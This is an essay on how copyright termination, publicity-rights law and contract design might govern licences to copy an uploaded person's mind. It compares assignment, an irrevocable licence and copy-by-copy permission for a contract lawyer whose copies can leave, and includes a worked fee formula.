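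In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (Rothman 2012), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman questions whether people should be able to transfer the older right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of someone's identity. She connects the problem with disputes over the sale of organs, blood, babies and personal data. One difficulty with a complete transfer is that the seller still needs what she has sold. A singer who assigned every commercial use of her voice would need the buyer's permission to take her next job, and a mind who assigned her copying right might need permission to wake up.

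Section 203 of the US Copyright Act, *Termination of transfers and licenses granted by the author*, lets authors take back rights they have transferred or licensed. They can do so during a five-year window that usually opens 35 years after they signed the grant, and they must give between two and ten years' notice. The section covers exclusive and non-exclusive grants made since 1978, except grants by will and grants of works made for hire. If nobody ends the grant, it continues.

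Authors can't sign this power away, because termination works "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". A publisher also can't have an author sign a second grant of the same rights along with the first, because a new grant is generally valid only if it is made after the termination takes effect, although the original buyer may negotiate one after receiving notice. A copying statute could borrow both protections, but it would need a much shorter wait before termination. It would also need its own rule about works made for hire, since a company that built an AI would say that the mind was one.

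### When the replica is a person

A performer's replica is a recording or an animation, so these laws protect only the performer. The NO FAKES bill defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead", which would probably exclude an upload. If the lawyer's body died in the scan, her heirs would control replicas of her voice and face for at least ten years. The upload might then need their permission to speak in public in a voice she regards as her own.

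The bill mainly targets people who make replicas available to the public, so a developer that privately ran a thousand copies of the lawyer to review contracts might not break it. The ban on assignment also ends at death, and it is hard to say when a mind with backups has died. If a power cut counted as death, a buyer could then offer to buy the rights from whoever administers her estate.

Ethical tests written for replicas have a similar gap. *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2024) quotes Danaher and Nyholm's principle, which lists conditions that are together enough to make a duplicate permissible. Suppose the lawyer consents throughout, clients save money and know they are dealing with a copy, the developer guards against leaks, and reviewing a contract doesn't require anyone's real presence. The developer would then seem to meet every condition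 even if the copy were begging to leave, unless the duty to reduce harm includes harm to the copy.

Danaher and Nyholm had partial recreations in mind, but their principle is easy to adapt. If the copy is a person, the lawyer can consent to its creation, but only the copy can consent to its continued use.

The copy also needs to be able to sue to enforce its own rights. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a commentary by the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, discusses the television series *Upload*, in which a company hosts the minds of people who have died. The main character accepts the company's terms while dying and loses his legal personhood as a result. The uploads then have no recourse if the company breaks the terms. If copies had the same legal status, a licence that promised them decent treatment would do little to protect them. Even if the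 lawyer could sue on their behalf, she might not bother once she has her fee.

### Ending a licence

Suppose the lawyer licenses 1,000 copies and cancels the licence when 600 are running. The developer may no longer start the other 400, but the lawyer can't recall the 600 because they are people.

Copyright law treats existing works in a similar way. A studio that made a film from a novel with permission may keep using the film after the novelist ends the grant, but it may not make another. The NO FAKES bill likewise allows continued use of replicas that a licence authorised. These rules protect the licensee's investment, whereas copies of a mind should survive the end of a licence because they have lives of their own. Their survival does not give the developer a right to their work.

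The contract has to allow existing copies to be restarted, because every restart begins a new instance. If cancellation ended all permission to start instances, each of the 600 copies would die at its next restart. The lawyer should therefore be able to cancel permission to create new people, but not permission to maintain those who already exist.

Even then, the lawyer can't be sure there will never be a 601st copy. Each copy has its own pattern, almost identical to hers on its first day, so a developer that had lost her permission could ask one of the copies instead. She could try to prevent this with a clause forbidding her copies to copy themselves, but they haven't signed it. The copies might agree among themselves to share the decision, as in the copy families that Hanson describes. If none of this satisfies her, she shouldn't permit the first copy.

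Cancelling might also be unfair to a developer that has built a data centre for the copies. Calabresi and Melamed's fourth rule for pollution disputes offers a compromise. It lets a neighbour stop a factory from polluting but requires her to compensate its owner. Similarly, the lawyer could cancel whenever she liked but would have to pay for investments the developer couldn't recover. The payment would need a ceiling, or she might never be able to afford to cancel. If she had received $500 for each of the 600 copies, for example, the contract could cap her liability at the $300,000 total.

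### Who keeps the file?

A developer that still has the file can ignore the cancellation, and an ordinary award of damages may not deter it. Suppose a court makes it pay 1,000 for each unauthorised copy, and each copy earns it 15 a day. Each copy covers its award in 67 days and is profitable after that. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the court has replaced the property rule that protected the lawyer with a liability rule, because anyone willing to pay 1,000 can copy her without asking. A better remedy would take all the developer's profit and add a penalty. Much of the money should go to the unauthorised copies, who will need hardware to run on.

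DigiDan, a program that researchers trained to write like Daniel Dennett, is a small real precedent for agreeing in advance who keeps a duplicate (Karpus and Strasser, 2025, *Persons and their Digital Replicas*). Dennett consented on the understanding that no third party would get access to it and that it wouldn't outlive him, and the researchers deleted it when he died. The arrangement depended on their keeping their word, and a company with millions of dollars at stake may be less reliable. If DigiDan had been a person, deleting him would have meant killing him. A copying licence may require the developer to delete the lawyer's stored file, but it may not require the developer to delete the people it has started from that file.

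The lawyer might instead leave the file with a trustee, an independent body that releases it only for copies she has approved. But once a copy runs on the developer's machines, the developer can save its state and have a file nearly as good as the original. For the arrangement to work, the trustee would have to host the copies too, and the developer would buy their work over a network.

This would cost more and would give the trustee power over any copy it hosts, since it could threaten to stop hosting it. One remedy is to split the key to the encrypted file among three trustees, so that any two can unlock it. A single dishonest trustee then couldn't start a copy from storage, and a single bankruptcy wouldn't prevent the lawyer from being restored after a crash. Splitting the key doesn't protect a copy that is already running, so somebody would still have to inspect the hosts, and copies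 would need a right to move between them.

Before each new copy is made, a trustee could also ask for the lawyer's approval on machines the developer doesn't control, and tell her how the previous copies have fared. Suppose she approves ten and learns after six months that seven have quit. She would have a good reason to refuse the eleventh, and she would have made her mistake ten times instead of a thousand. Frederick thinks people find out what suits them by trying it. Separate approvals let her do this, although her copies bear most of the burden of the experiment.

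### Three contracts for the lawyer

Suppose a developer offers the contract lawyer three contracts. The first assigns her copying right to the developer outright. The second grants an irrevocable, non-exclusive licence to start up to 1,000 copies from today's save and lets the developer set the copies' working conditions. The third requires her permission for each copy and lets every copy refuse the work, leave, and control its own further copying.

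| Objection | Assignment | Irrevocable licence | Permission copy by copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up her later freedom to decide | Not met | Partly met: she loses control of one save | Met, except for copies already running |
| The buyer could prevent her from restarting | Not met without an exception for upkeep | Met | Met |
| Copies must do work they never agreed to | Not met | Not met | Met, if leaving is a practical option |
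| One signature obtained under pressure could settle everything | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Copying harms other workers and voters | Not met | Partly met: at most 1,000 copies from the developer | Not met without a public limit |

An exception for upkeep would make the assignment much safer for the lawyer, but the buyer could still decide how many people to start from her pattern, on terms she never sees. The irrevocable licence is easier to defend where she is concerned, since it leaves her own life largely intact. Its weakness is that a copy that depends on the developer for hardware may obey the developer, even though nobody can hold the copy to her promise to work.

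The third contract is the best because it lets the copies, who never consented to the licence, decide for themselves whether to stay. A developer that signs it also can't argue that its copies would never have existed on better terms, since it has agreed to start them on terms that let them leave. But a copy must be able to use that freedom, so it should start without debt and with enough money to rent hardware elsewhere while it looks for other work.

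The licence also needs a right to leave permanently, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering. How much this right achieves depends on what counts as reloading the person who left. Suppose a copy works for a month, objects and leaves. A narrow rule would stop the developer from ever running that copy's saves against its wishes, but the developer could still use the lawyer's original save to start another copy with the same character that hasn't objected yet. Under the third contract, the developer would need the lawyer's permission each time, so she would notice if it did this every evening.

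A wider rule could apply to the original save as well. For example, if a quarter of the copies from one save had asked to leave a job, the developer could not start any more copies from it for that job. Their objections are good evidence of what the next copy will think, since it will begin with the same memories and character. A threshold seems better than a veto, which would let a single unhappy copy prevent the creation of others who would have liked the work.

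Repeated permission gives the lawyer little protection if the developer has shaped her wishes, or can rerun her until she approves.

The third contract also doesn't protect other contract lawyers, because the original and her copies might all be happy to keep granting permissions while wages fell. Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning about the polluter's neighbours suggests a public rule here, such as a tax on each new copy or a limit on how many a developer may start in a year.

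### What would be left to sell?

A developer may object that these terms leave nothing worth buying. It wants a workforce it can plan around, but under the third contract the people it gets may resign on their first day and license themselves to a competitor. The terms also hurt sellers. Block's father, who needs a million dollars to save his child, would raise much less from a permission he could cancel than from an assignment.

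Part of the answer is that a copy who can leave still saves the developer the cost of training somebody. Suppose it costs 50,000 to train another lawyer and 2,000 to start a copy, and that the developer would pay either worker the same wage. For each copy, the developer deposits 20,000 with the trustee. The money goes to the copy if it leaves early and back to the developer if it stays. If a share *q* of the copies stay, the highest fee the developer would pay the original for each copy is

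*F* = 50,000*q* − 2,000 − 20,000(1 − *q*).

If every copy were certain to stay, the fee could be as high as 48,000. If 80 per cent stay, it could be 34,000. It falls to zero when about 31 per cent stay, and below that the developer would lose money by starting copies. On these made-up figures, the freedom to leave lowers the fee considerably, but some deals remain worthwhile, and it prevents those that most copies would reject. It also gives the lawyer a financial reason to insist on work that her copies will like.

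These are maximum fees, and competition would lower them. Other lawyers could offer their own patterns, and so could the lawyer's copies, whose patterns are nearly the same as hers. She might be able to charge a lot for the first few permissions and very little for the hundredth.

Experience with performers gives the reply some support. According to TheWrap, artists are already licensing their likenesses to AI companies, and Google, OpenAI and IBM support the NO FAKES bill. Companies that might buy such licences therefore seem willing to accept a right that nobody can assign and a ten-year limit. But a performer's replica can't resign, so this is weak evidence of what they would pay for a copy that can resign.

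An assignment would fetch a higher price partly because it includes power over the lawyer's restarts, and a licence would fetch more if the copies couldn't leave. The copies' freedom was never hers to sell, so she has no more claim to the money she would have made from it than a landlord has to the rent on his neighbour's house. Power over her own restarts is hers, so she does lose something if the law forbids its sale, and a desperate seller like Block's father could fairly resent the ban. The best reason to forbid the sale anyway is that a buyer who controls whether she wakes up can make her agree to almost anything else.

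The formula also shows a problem that better terms won't solve. Developers will pay most for minds whose copies rarely leave, and *q* is high both for a mind that likes the work and for one that somebody has made unable to object.
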